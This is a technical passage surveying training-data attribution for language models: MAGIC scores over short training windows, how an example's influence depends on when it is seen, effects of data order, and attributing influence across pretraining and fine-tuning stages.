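Lee and colleagues then computed attribution scores for short continuations of training, which they call windows. Each window starts from a saved checkpoint, and its scores cover only the blocks used in that window. For the 152-million-parameter model, they chose four checkpoints from before, during and after the rise in arithmetic accuracy. Each window ran for 100 steps on 25,600 blocks that the model hadn't seen before. They retrained each window 48 times with a random 1% of the blocks removed, and measured the effect on eight queries.

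| Window | Problems solved at the start, out of 200 | Median LDS | Range across queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Skill appearing | 17 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| Skill forming | 89 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| Skill present | 174 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

MAGIC's predictions were close to perfect in three of the windows and still good in the fourth, when the skill was first appearing. All four windows used the same learning rate and number of steps, so neither can explain why the predictions were less accurate in the fourth. The results also show that the scores can be accurate before the model solves any test problem, because the loss on the answers changes while every complete answer is still wrong.

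The 86-million-parameter model gave a rougher idea of how long a window can be. With 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, but 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Batch size also seemed to matter, with scores of 0.97 to 0.99 for 512 blocks per step and 0.08 for 64. But the windows in the batch-size comparison contained a fixed amount of data, which took 25 steps at 512 blocks per step and would take 200 at 64. Lee and colleagues didn't run the 100-step window with 512 blocks per step on this model, which would have helped separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps.

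An average can also hide individual failures. In the window before the skill appeared in the 86-million-parameter model, the LDS was 0.61, but the scores failed the retraining check for two of the eight queries. A developer who cares about one query should look at that query's correlation.

Using windows also reduces the compute needed for the check. Retraining one window of the 152-million-parameter model's training run 48 times processes about 2.5 million blocks, about 40% as many as the whole run. Checking full-run scores with 48 subsets would take 48 full runs.

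### Reconciling the results

At 0.4% to 0.5% growth per step, the backward vector would become 11 to 20 times larger over 600 steps, the length of the ResNet-9 run for which MAGIC scored 0.96. That is far less than the factor of $10^{53}$ over Lee and colleagues' full run of 30,518 steps, so the near-perfect results for short runs are compatible with the failure over the full run.

The 86-million-parameter model's scores were already poor at 200 steps, which is harder to explain. MAGIC scored 0.983 on the GPT-2 run in *Bergson*, which was longer, at 288 steps. That run used the settings of Ilyas and Engstrom, whose peak learning rate of 0.0008 was four times the constant rate in Lee and colleagues' windows. So there is no single number of steps or learning rate beyond which MAGIC stops working.

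Smoothness may be one reason for the difference, since Ilyas and Engstrom used either a smooth training procedure or an already pretrained model. But Lee and colleagues' windows began thousands of steps into training, well after the few hundred steps that Ilyas and Engstrom found sufficient, so training for a long time first doesn't guarantee accurate scores over the next few hundred steps. Lee and colleagues' model was also learning a new ability at a constant learning rate, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom lowered the rate toward the end of training. No experiment has tested these differences separately.

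### Why the correlations aren't comparable

It would also be a mistake to compare MAGIC's 0.983 on GPT-2 with the 0.84 for AdamW-influence and conclude that MAGIC is more accurate by that margin. The numbers come from different tests:

| Source | Data removed | Retraining | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | One example from one step | Same run | 0.84, GPT-2 |
| *LoRIF* | One example from the whole run | Average over 50 seeds | 0.40, GPT-2 |
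| Ilyas and Engstrom | A random 1% | Same run | 0.96, ResNet-9 |
| Bae and colleagues | A random half | Average over several seeds | 0.46, Fashion-MNIST |

Removing single examples tests whether a method can rank individual effects, including the many tiny ones. In a test on random subsets, the examples with large effects account for most of the differences, so errors in scoring the other examples hardly affect the result.

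Suppose 500 of 50,000 training examples have large effects, half of them +1 and half −1, and a method predicts these exactly. The other 49,500 have effects of about 0.01 in either direction, and the method's predictions for them are random numbers of the same size. Across single examples, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects is about 0.03, because the method gets almost every example wrong. A random 1% subset contains about five examples with large effects, and these largely determine the subset's total effect. Across such subsets, the same predictions, added up, have a rank correlation above 0.95 with the true totals.

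The tests also differ in how much they strain the linear approximation and in whether they average over seeds. There is no general conversion between these correlations, so a fair comparison has to use the same model, removals and retrained runs for both methods. Deng and colleagues didn't include MAGIC in their tests.

### What carries over to another run

Even scores that pass the retraining check may be of little use for understanding a different run. Lee and colleagues' block rankings changed almost completely with the batch size or optimizer, and changing only the random seed had a similar effect, with correlations of 0.00 to 0.08. The top 5% of blocks in one run overlapped with the top 5% in another about as much as expected by chance.

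This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the scores of individual blocks to choose data for a future model, even if the scores have a high LDS. Averaging scores over more runs reduces the problem only slowly. If the scores from any two runs have a correlation of 0.05, two separate averages must each cover 19 runs to reach a correlation of 0.5 with each other.

Patterns by type of data were much more stable. For the most helpful 5% and most harmful 5% of blocks, Lee and colleagues divided each data type's share of the group by its share of the window. Chance would give a ratio of 1. The table shows the ratios for the window in which the skill was appearing. It also shows the results of a separate experiment that continued training from the same checkpoint for eight epochs with part of the data removed, repeated with three seeds.

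| Data type | Ratio among most helpful | Ratio among most harmful | Problems solved after removal, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Worked examples and primitive facts were overrepresented in both groups across batch sizes, optimizers, seeds and both model sizes. The overrepresentation was weaker in fully trained 86-million-parameter models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the data in the windows, since those models had already seen all the arithmetic blocks but none of the web blocks.

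The ratios show which types of data have large effects, but not whether a type helps overall. Worked examples were almost as common among the most harmful blocks as among the most helpful, yet a model trained without them learned nothing useful for the test. The four arithmetic types rank in the same order by ratio as by the damage caused by removing them, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The gain from removing web text is hard to interpret because the removal also raised arithmetic's share of the data from 50% to 57%.

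Adding up the scores couldn't have predicted the result for worked examples. Each data type's average score was close to zero and changed sign between windows. Removing an entire type for eight epochs is also a far bigger change than removing 1% of the blocks for 100 steps. A developer still has to train a model without a type of data to find out whether the model needs it.

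## How an example's influence depends on when it was seen

An example can have a large influence at one point in training and almost none at another. In the unrolled formula, its influence depends on when it was seen through three factors: the gradient, which depends on the model's state when the example arrives, the learning rate at that step, and how much later updates change the resulting shift. The three-point example used a constant learning rate, so only the gradient and the effect of later updates varied. In most real runs all three factors change at once, so a plot of influence over time doesn't show which one caused a rise or fall.

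### High, low and rising influence

Wang and colleagues plotted how the average influence of training examples changed over a whole run. They used their data value embeddings, which store each example's predicted effect on the final parameters. They trained Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile and scored each batch by its effect on the final model's loss on held-out text. Influence was very high in a brief early phase, while the loss was falling fast. It then stayed low for a long stretch and rose gradually toward the end.

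The paper attributes the early peak to the size of the gradients, which were large for about the first 2,000 steps and then shrank quickly. Later training erased much of the early examples' influence, but it was so large at first that they still ended up with more influence than later examples. After the early phase, gradients stayed roughly the same size, so among later examples, the most influential were those followed by the fewest updates.

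An example seen during the low phase can rank below other examples even when the query is an exact copy of it. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for three epochs and used a training passage about a military video game as the query. After the first epoch, a passage about war history ranked higher than the video game passage itself, because the model had seen the video game passage during the low phase. After the second and third epochs, the video game passage was the most influential example.

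They also tested the phases by changing the training data. At some steps, they drew twice as many examples as the batch needed and kept the half whose gradients best matched those of a validation batch. Selecting examples this way only in the early phase, which was less than 4% of training, gave about half the improvement of selecting them throughout. Selecting them in the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 gave 96% of the full improvement, so selection in between added little.

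This is stronger evidence than the scores because it comes from real training runs, but the reported figures are inconsistent. If 2,000 steps are less than 4% of the run, the run has more than 50,000 steps, and at least 60% of them come after step 20,000. Yet Wang and colleagues report that the early and late periods together cover less than half of training, and that restricting selection to these periods cuts the computation it needs more than fivefold, so it is unclear how much of the run they could skip.

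### What the learning-rate schedule contributes

The plot shows influence divided by the learning rate. Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve, so the effect of removing a batch could follow a very different pattern from the one plotted. The table illustrates this with invented gradients and survival rates, and a cosine schedule that falls to zero.

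| When the model sees the example | Gradient length | Share of the shift that survives | Influence per unit of learning rate | Learning rate, relative to its peak | Actual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through the warm-up | 20 | 10% | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Halfway through training | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 95% of the way through | 1 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Influence per unit of learning rate rises late in training, but actual influence keeps falling. Dividing by the learning rate doesn't entirely remove the schedule's effect. When the later learning rates are low, the remaining updates erase less of an example's influence, which by itself raises the late scores.

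The early peak may partly come from using the SGD formula for a model trained with AdamW, because large early gradients don't cause correspondingly large AdamW updates. The run also scaled down any batch gradient with a norm above 1. The selection experiment doesn't depend on the formula and still suggests that early data matters.

Measuring influence on the final loss also lowers the scores of examples seen in the middle of the run, because later examples can replace an earlier one that the model relied on for half the run.

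The same three phases appeared when Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch on either dataset. But when they continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile, influence didn't rise at the end. It did rise when they continued training on the smaller Wikipedia dataset for three epochs, and they attribute that rise to overfitting.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, studied the schedule more directly. After training a model, they ran it on every training batch again and plotted the loss against the batch's position in training. The batches were random samples of the same data, so a model that retained them all equally would give a flat line. The actual curves had a dip, usually in the later part of training, and the final model did best on the batches in that dip. It did about as well on the earliest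 batches as on unseen text.

The learning rate and weight decay largely determined where the dip fell. Because weight decay keeps shrinking the parameters, the final ones are a weighted sum of all the updates. With $\lambda$ for the weight decay setting, the update at step $k$ has the weight

$$c_k = \eta_k\lambda\prod_{j=k+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda).$$

An update has more influence if the learning rate was high at the time and weight decay has shrunk it only slightly since. At the peak settings of Wang and colleagues' run, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, an update takes about 33,000 steps to shrink to 37% of its original size.

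These weights alone predicted too large an effect for early batches. An early update may still be present in the parameters but no longer help with its own batch, because the rest of the model has changed around it. Bergsma and colleagues therefore predict the shape of the curve as

$$1 - \sqrt{c(t)}\;t^m,$$

where $t$ is the fraction of training completed, $c(t)$ is the rescaled weight, and a larger $m$ discounts early updates more. They demonstrated the need for the second factor with two models of 3.9 billion parameters. Both runs used the same data, learning rates, weight decay and batch size, but one started from scratch and the other from a trained checkpoint. The update weights were identical, yet the curves had different shapes, as the formula predicted.

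A low loss on old training data doesn't prove that the data had much influence on other text, so Bergsma and colleagues also ran placement tests. They trained 610-million-parameter models on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a code-rich mix. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code mix in a different tenth of the run. The held-out code loss was always lowest when the code mix was placed at the dip in the curve. With a schedule that cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the best position was before the cut, even though the ordinary training loss fell steadily after the cut.

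These tests seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the first few percent of training matter most. But the tests measured how well the model retained one specialized kind of data, whereas Wang and colleagues measured the general loss. Early data could improve a model's general abilities even if the model retains little of the data's specific content.

A very low learning rate can also make late data almost irrelevant. Bergsma and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers ended training with math problems and saw strong gains for the 8-billion-parameter model but none for the 405-billion-parameter one. The larger model trained on this data for only about three steps, while the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero. This plausibly explains the difference, though the larger model may also have had less left to learn from the problems.

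### Influence that changes sign

The learning rate can change the size of an example's influence, but it can't explain why the same example helps at one stage and hurts at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that such reversals occur when a model moves from one way of solving a task to another.

They use the Bayesian influence function. It requires many small random changes to a checkpoint's parameters, with the loss on every example recorded each time. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together, giving one more weight should lower the loss on the other:

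$$\text{influence of } i \text{ on } j = -\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j).$$

A negative value means example $i$ helps with example $j$. The calculation needs no inverse Hessian and works at any checkpoint. It measures sensitivity at that checkpoint, whereas unrolling estimates the effect on the final model.

Suppose the parameters could be in either of two regions, each with its own solution. If $\pi$ is the probability of the first, switching between the regions adds

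$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

to the covariance, where $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the differences in the average loss on the two examples. This term peaks when the regions are equally likely. At $\pi = 0.5$ it is about five times as large as at $\pi = 0.95$. If the new solution improves both examples, each helps the other during the transition. If it improves one and worsens the other, the term makes them harm each other. The argument describes an idealized Bayesian learner, and Lee, Smith and colleagues acknowledge that its link to SGD remains a theoretical gap.

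One test of the prediction used a small linear network that learned the features of eight living things. The network learned to distinguish animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. During the first stage, training on the dog improved the network's predictions for the sparrow, since both are animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made those predictions worse.

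Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern. The researchers showed the sampling settings that agreed best with retraining, so the match slightly overstates the agreement. They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a 10,000-epoch run, and measured the loss during the removal. Removing it around epoch 3,000 hurt learning about the cat the most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. These effects may not last until the end of training, since the network has enough capacity to fit all eight examples.

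In Pythia-14M, influence averaged over types of token could change from helpful to harmful during training. Very early on, training on opening brackets and similar marks helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa. As the model learned to tell the two apart, training on either kind made it worse at predicting the other.

A timed intervention provides stronger evidence for language models. Lee, Smith and colleagues trained a three-million-parameter transformer and followed its induction heads, the parts that learn to continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", an induction head predicts "B". In otherwise identical runs, the researchers multiplied the loss on tokens of this kind by four during a single 500-step window:

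- In the earliest windows, the extra weight delayed the induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming.
- Between steps 2,000 and 2,500, it made little difference to when they formed.
- In windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000, it sped them up. They formed as early as step 5,000, compared with about step 7,000 in the unmodified run.

The same training signal can therefore slow or speed up the learning of a skill, depending on what the model has already learned. This makes a single score for an example harder to interpret when the model sees that example several times. A helpful effect in one epoch and a harmful one in another could cancel out, leaving a score near zero for an example that mattered both times.

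### Data types before, during and after a skill appears

The four 100-step windows in *MathaMAGICal* differed mainly in how much of the skill the model had already learned, so they help separate the model's state from the other causes of timing effects.

Worked examples were most overrepresented among the most influential 5% of blocks before the model could solve any problem, and primitive facts were most overrepresented as the skill emerged. Web text had less than a quarter of its expected share of these blocks until the model had nearly mastered the problems. By then, each type's share of the most influential blocks was approaching its share of the data.

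The most harmful blocks followed the same pattern, so the shares again reflect the size of the effects, not their direction. A typical block's effect shrank as the loss on the test answers fell, but it grew relative to the remaining loss and then leveled off.

The model may have learned the overall procedure from worked examples before it needed accurate arithmetic for the individual steps. But worked examples also have the same layout as the test problems, so the model may instead have been learning the layout first. The experiment would need to be repeated with a different test layout to tell these explanations apart. All four windows also came from a single parent run.

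### Traces of training order

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found evidence, without using influence scores, that models retain recent data better. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, they compared the probabilities a language model assigned to its training texts with the order in which it was trained on them. They call this effect palimpsestic memorization, after parchments on which traces of older writing remain under the new.

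The models tended to give higher probabilities to texts they had seen later in training. Because developers shuffle the data, a text's position shouldn't depend on its content. The probabilities from a model trained on nearly the same data in a different order showed almost no correlation with the first model's order.

The correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1. Even with a correlation of 0.1, one could tell which of two texts came later only about 53% of the time. But with a million texts, chance alone typically produces a correlation of only about 0.001, so the researchers could detect very weak effects. They also used the training order to find that Pythia-2.8B-deduped had almost certainly trained on the version of the Pile with duplicates, contrary to its documentation.

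Even after one of the open OLMo models had trained on another 544 billion tokens, Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order in which it saw its data during the first epoch. Later training doesn't completely erase the trace of earlier data, but the trace left by a single text's position is tiny.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, looked for traces of training order in a model's internal activations. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on six datasets in turn, each with facts about different people under made-up names, and then averaged the model's activations for the names from each dataset. Along one direction in activation space, the six averages lined up in the order of training. A linear classifier could tell names in the first dataset from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names the classifier hadn't been trained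 on.

The learning rate was constant and there was no weight decay, so neither a learning rate schedule nor weight decay can explain the result. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier dataset again, that dataset's average moved to the most recent end of the line. Training on one dataset for 15 epochs instead of five also moved its average further in that direction, so recency isn't the whole explanation. After another 30 epochs on all six datasets mixed together, the classifier was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

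### Effects of the order itself

Attribution scores estimate what would change if an example had more or less weight, with the order of the data held fixed. They can't directly show what the model would have learned from the same examples in another order.

The order matters because each update changes the gradients that follow. Suppose a model takes one SGD step on batch A and one on batch B, with gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ and Hessians $H_A$ and $H_B$ at the starting point. The difference between going from A to B and going from B to A is approximately

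$$\eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A - H_A\,g_B).$$

The effect of order is small for one pair of steps, but *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) argues that such effects can build up if the order is consistent. Ten thousand equal nudges in the same direction add up to 10,000 times one nudge, while in random directions they typically add up to only about 100 times one nudge.

LeDoux trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973, using 0.3% of the possible problems. Two orderings of the examples, each repeated in every epoch, led to 99.5% accuracy on new problems after 487 and 659 epochs. One of these orderings was random. Reshuffling the same examples every epoch led to only 0.30% accuracy after 5,000 epochs, and an ordering designed to be unhelpful prevented learning.

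The result shows that order alone can determine whether a network learns a task, so someone could manipulate a model without changing any example. It is much weaker evidence about language models that train for one epoch, because their training never repeats an order. The order would need some other consistent structure for its effects to build up in the same way.

*Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) took an early step toward predicting how an example's influence depends on when it is seen, by simulating training runs. The simulator can estimate the loss on a query after each step of a proposed training sequence, instead of giving each example one fixed score.

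Even a very simple simulator can represent the effect of order. Suppose example A halves the query's current loss and example B lowers it by 1. Starting from a loss of 4, A followed by B gives 1, while B followed by A gives 1.5. A simulator can also represent an example whose effect changes sign. If an example halves the loss and then adds 1, it lowers a loss of 4 to 3 but raises a loss of 1 to 1.5. But a simulator that tracks only the current loss can't distinguish two models that have the same loss but have learned different things.

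### Timing effects in other runs

The effects of the learning-rate schedule carry over best. Bergsma and colleagues fitted the exponent $m$ in their formula on models with 111 million parameters, then predicted the curves for models with up to 3.3 billion. The predicted and actual curves correlated at about 0.98. The team also added math-heavy data to the continued training of a 3.9-billion-parameter model. Adding the data halfway through, near the predicted dip, worked better than adding it at the end for all three learning rates they tried, although the differences were small.

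The stages at which a model learns a skill may also recur in another training run, but not necessarily at the same steps. Lee, Smith and colleagues trained their own copy of Pythia-14M with the data in a different order, and the influence between repeated patterns again rose sharply as the induction heads formed. A developer could look for a similar stage in a new run, but would have to measure the skill to find it rather than rely on the step count.

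Timing effects for individual examples are much less reliable. In another experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, both training stages covered the same people but used different questions about them. A classifier could identify which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and the signal disappeared after mixed training.

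## Separating the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning data

Developers pretrain most language models on a large general collection of text, then fine-tune them on smaller, specialized datasets. If a fine-tuned chatbot gives a harmful answer, its developer may want to know which pretraining documents and which fine-tuning examples contributed to it.

### Why pooling the datasets fails

The simplest approach is to put both datasets into one classical influence formula, as though the model had trained on them together. Bae and colleagues point out that this assumes the final parameters are optimal for both datasets. Fine-tuning usually moves the model away from the optimum for the pretraining data, and the model may forget much of what it learned in pretraining.

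Even the sign of a score can then be wrong. For example, suppose the one-parameter model whose loss is half the squared distance to each point pretrains to convergence on 100 points with a mean of 0, then fine-tunes on 100 points with a mean of 10 and stops halfway, at 5. Without a pretraining point at 1, pretraining would have ended about 0.01 lower. Half of that difference would have remained after fine-tuning, so the final parameter would have been about 0.005 lower. The pooled formula divides the point's gradient at the final parameter, 5 − 1 = 4, by the 200 points and predicts that removing the point would raise the final parameter by 0.02. The gradient is large only because fine-tuning moved the model away from the pretraining data.

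A correct calculation keeps the stages in order. Let $\mathcal{A}_1$ map the pretraining data weights $w_1$ to the pretrained parameters, and let $\mathcal{A}_2$ map those parameters and the fine-tuning weights $w_2$ to the final ones. The query value is

$$f(w_1,w_2)=\phi\big(\mathcal{A}_2(w_2,\mathcal{A}_1(w_1))\big).$$

By the chain rule, the influence of a pretraining example depends on how it shifts the pretrained parameters, how much of that shift remains after fine-tuning, and how the remaining shift affects the model's behavior on the query. The main difficulty is estimating how much of the shift remains.

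### Chaining two influence functions

Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, extended the classical formula to models trained in two stages. They began with fine-tuning that freezes the pretrained parameters $W$ and trains only new layers $\Theta$. A shift in $W$ affects the query directly, and it also moves the optimum for the new layers. Let $G$ be the average pretraining loss over $m$ examples, $g$ the loss on the example in question, and $F$ the average fine-tuning loss. The effect of removing the example is then

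$$\text{change in query}\approx\frac{1}{m}\Big[\nabla_W\phi-F_{W\Theta}F_{\Theta\Theta}^{-1}\nabla_\Theta\phi\Big]^\top\big[H_G^{-1}\nabla g\big]_W.$$

Here $F_{\Theta\Theta}$ and $F_{W\Theta}$ contain second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, and $[\cdot]_W$ keeps only the entries for $W$. The last bracket is the classical estimate of how the example shifts the pretrained parameters.

Fine-tuning that also updates $W$ is harder to handle. If the fine-tuning loss had a single minimum and training reached it, the starting point wouldn't matter, and pretraining data would have no influence at all. In practice, networks tend to settle near where they started. To represent this, Chen and colleagues assume that fine-tuning minimizes $F$ plus a penalty, $\alpha\|W-\bar W\|^2$, on the distance from the pretrained parameters $\bar W$. If the two stages share all their parameters, the formula becomes

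$$\text{change in query}\approx\frac{1}{m}\,\nabla\phi^\top\,2\alpha\,(H_F+2\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_G^{-1}\nabla g.$$

The pretraining gradient and Hessian come from the pretrained model, and the other terms come from the fine-tuned one. Along a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $\sigma$, fine-tuning preserves a fraction $2\alpha/(\sigma+2\alpha)$ of the shift in the pretrained weights. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't penalize distance from the pretrained weights, so the user has to choose $\alpha$ and has no training setting to copy.

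To test the scores, Chen and colleagues pretrained a small network to tell birds from frogs in CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on the other eight classes. They then removed individual pretraining images, repeated both stages, and measured the change in loss on the eight-class test set. The Pearson correlation between the scores and the measured changes was 0.62 when the pretrained parameters were frozen during fine-tuning and 0.40 when fine-tuning updated them. In a similar test on handwritten digits with frozen parameters, the correlation was 0.47, and it dropped to 0.17 when they computed the scores without the Hessians.

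The scores were less useful for cleaning the pretraining data. Removing the most harmful 10% of the images raised accuracy on the eight classes from 58.15% to 58.36%. That is about 17 more correct answers on 8,000 test images, which could easily be noise. As one would expect, tripling the fine-tuning examples and steps reduced the average size of the pretraining scores, from 0.22 to 0.15.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the penalty version to language models with up to three billion parameters, using EK-FAC for both Hessians. Its formula leaves out the constant factor of $2\alpha$, which doesn't change the ranking of pretraining examples but means the scores no longer predict how much the query would change.

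In a check of the assumption that fine-tuned models stay close to their starting points, the parameter vectors of two fine-tuned models had moved from their pretrained values by at most 8% of their original length. However, short fine-tuning without any penalty would also leave the parameters nearby, so this is weak evidence for the penalty.

They then asked BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model, factual questions such as where a person was born, and ranked a set of sentences by their influence on the answer. Sentences that state the fact ranked higher under the two-stage formula than under a one-stage formula that uses only the fine-tuned model. This advantage mostly disappeared when they raised the damping to 0.0001. The test measures how well each formula retrieves sentences that state the fact, which may not be the sentences the model learned it from.

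An example from another model, dolly-v2-3b, shows that an article can be relevant to an answer without causing it. The model answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The highest-scoring Wikipedia article contains the opposite claim, that they are not a tradition in China, and describes a similar cookie from Kyoto. Bao and colleagues also shortlisted articles by similarity to the question before computing scores, so a match in topic is not evidence that the influence formula works.

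### Using the length of fine-tuning instead of a penalty

SOURCE can treat pretraining and fine-tuning as separate segments. It then calculates how much of a shift survives from the learning rate, number of steps and curvature of fine-tuning, so it needs no penalty. For an example among the $N_1$ in the pretraining dataset, the formula is

$$\text{change in query}\approx\frac{1}{N_1}\nabla\phi(\theta_T)^\top\exp(-\bar\eta_2K_2\bar H_2)\,\big(I-\exp(-\bar\eta_1K_1\bar H_1)\big)\bar H_1^{-1}\bar g_1.$$

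The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for pretraining and fine-tuning. Everything to the right of the first exponential, divided by $N_1$, is the shift at the end of pretraining. The first exponential shrinks this shift according to the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. In the one-parameter example, the shift is −0.01 and the exponential is 0.5, which gives the correct change of −0.005.

The table shows the fraction of a shift that survives under SOURCE, when fine-tuning has $\bar\eta_2K_2=10$, and under two settings of the penalty.

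| Curvature of the fine-tuning loss | SOURCE | Penalty, $2\alpha=0.1$ | Penalty, $2\alpha=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting $2\alpha$ to $1/(\bar\eta_2K_2)$, which is 0.1 here, gives nearly the same result as SOURCE in flat directions but preserves too much of a shift in steep ones. A penalty 100 times smaller removes half of a shift that such short fine-tuning would barely change.

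Bae and colleagues tested the two-stage version of SOURCE on image classifiers. For RotatedMNIST, they trained a small network for 20 epochs on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 epochs on digits rotated by 30 degrees. For PACS, they trained a ResNet-50 for 30 epochs on cartoons, photos and sketches, then for 10 epochs on art paintings. They removed random halves of the first-stage data and measured the effect on test images of the kind used in the second stage. For each task, they trained 2,000 models, 20 on each of 100 subsets.

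SOURCE had the highest linear datamodeling scores (LDS), and its scores from one model were usually higher than the other methods' averages over ten models. On RotatedMNIST, removing the first-stage images that SOURCE ranked as most helpful flipped more second-stage predictions than removing the images the other methods chose.

For influence functions and TRAK, the researchers had to pool the two datasets. The results are therefore good evidence for separating the stages, but they don't show that SOURCE is better than the two-stage formula with a penalty. Bao and colleagues wanted to make that comparison but had no implementation of SOURCE. Lee and colleagues later tried to run an implementation on their arithmetic models, but it reached their 24-hour limit while still preparing its first segment.

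The tests were also easier than tracing a chatbot's behavior to its pretraining data. Both stages used the same set of classes, whereas web pages and chatbot conversations differ in format as well as content. The ResNet-50 had been through an earlier round of pretraining, and the calculation did not score that data.

### Starting from the pretrained checkpoint

A developer who only wants to know about fine-tuning data can treat the pretrained parameters as fixed, as Ilyas and Engstrom did with Gemma-2B. The amount of computation then depends on the length of fine-tuning, not pretraining. This correctly calculates the influence of $w_2$ but gives no scores for $w_1$.

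When MAGIC's backward pass reaches the start of fine-tuning, it has the gradient of the query with respect to the pretrained parameters. A developer could use this in place of the query gradient in an approximate attribution method for pretraining. This would replace the guess about how much of a shift survives fine-tuning with an exact derivative. The developer would still need to check the combined scores by retraining.

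Fine-tuning scores also can't explain why one pretrained model learns more than another from the same fine-tuning data. Lee and colleagues pretrained two 86-million-parameter models without arithmetic, one on code and the other on web text. They then trained both on arithmetic for the same 800 steps. Of 200 held-out problems that required adding and then multiplying, the code-pretrained model solved 130 and the web-pretrained model solved 26.

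MAGIC's scores for short windows within the arithmetic phase had almost perfect LDS values for both models (0.995 and 0.996). In both models, worked examples were overrepresented among the most helpful and most harmful blocks. These results don't indicate a fivefold difference in ability between the models.

The retraining check can't detect the difference either, because every retrained model starts from the same checkpoint as the original. Any advantage from the checkpoint is present in all of them, so it cancels out when the researchers compare their losses. A high LDS means that the scores predict the effect of removing arithmetic blocks from this phase, given its starting point, which can be true even if those blocks account for only part of the skill.

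Removing whole types of arithmetic data had similar effects on both models. Lee and colleagues continued training each model for 600 steps from a checkpoint before its accuracy rose, with two random seeds. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

| Data removed | Web-pretrained model | Code-pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Random blocks | 129.5 | 160.5 |
| Worked examples | 0 | 0 |
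| Primitive facts | 113 | 153.5 |
| Code traces | 135 | 160 |
| Verbal procedures | 140.5 | 170.5 |

The code-pretrained model did just as well without the traces of arithmetic written as code, so the benefit of code pretraining didn't depend on learning from them. The web-pretrained model did far better in these longer runs than in the original 800 steps, which suggests that code pretraining mainly sped up learning. The two models continued from different points, so the columns aren't an exact comparison of learning speed.

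Finding out which code documents helped would require pretraining scores or new pretraining runs. A developer who saw only the arithmetic scores might keep improving the worked examples when a different pretraining mix would help more. The experiment used one pretrained model of each kind, so the exact size of the gap may not be reliable.

### Effects that appear only in a later stage

Pretraining data can also affect a model in ways that don't show immediately after fine-tuning. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a one-billion-parameter OLMo model already trained on about 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of those drafts.

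All six copies then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Next, the same direct preference optimization (DPO) trained them to favor the better of two responses. After supervised fine-tuning, the safety-text and web-text copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then reduced the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy. The other four kinds of text gave little or no protection against this drop.

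The 8.2-point difference is an average over three sets of harmful requests and three random seeds. The difference on individual sets ranged from 3.3 to 16.2 points. Lu and colleagues found a similar difference when they replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on a mathematical task, and when they repeated the DPO experiment with a Pythia model.

Two further copies received the same web text and safety text in opposite orders, and the protection depended on the safety text coming last. The protection almost disappeared when the amount of final text was only a few hundredths of a percent of the amount used in earlier training. The effect may therefore be small for models pretrained on trillions of tokens, unless their developers also use much more text in the final period.

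The choice of query can therefore hide a dataset's influence. If the query is the refusal rate after supervised fine-tuning, the safety text should get a total score near zero. To detect its influence, the query has to come from the model after DPO, and the calculation has to pass through every stage in between. SOURCE can do this by adding a segment for each stage, but Bae and colleagues tested it with only two stages.

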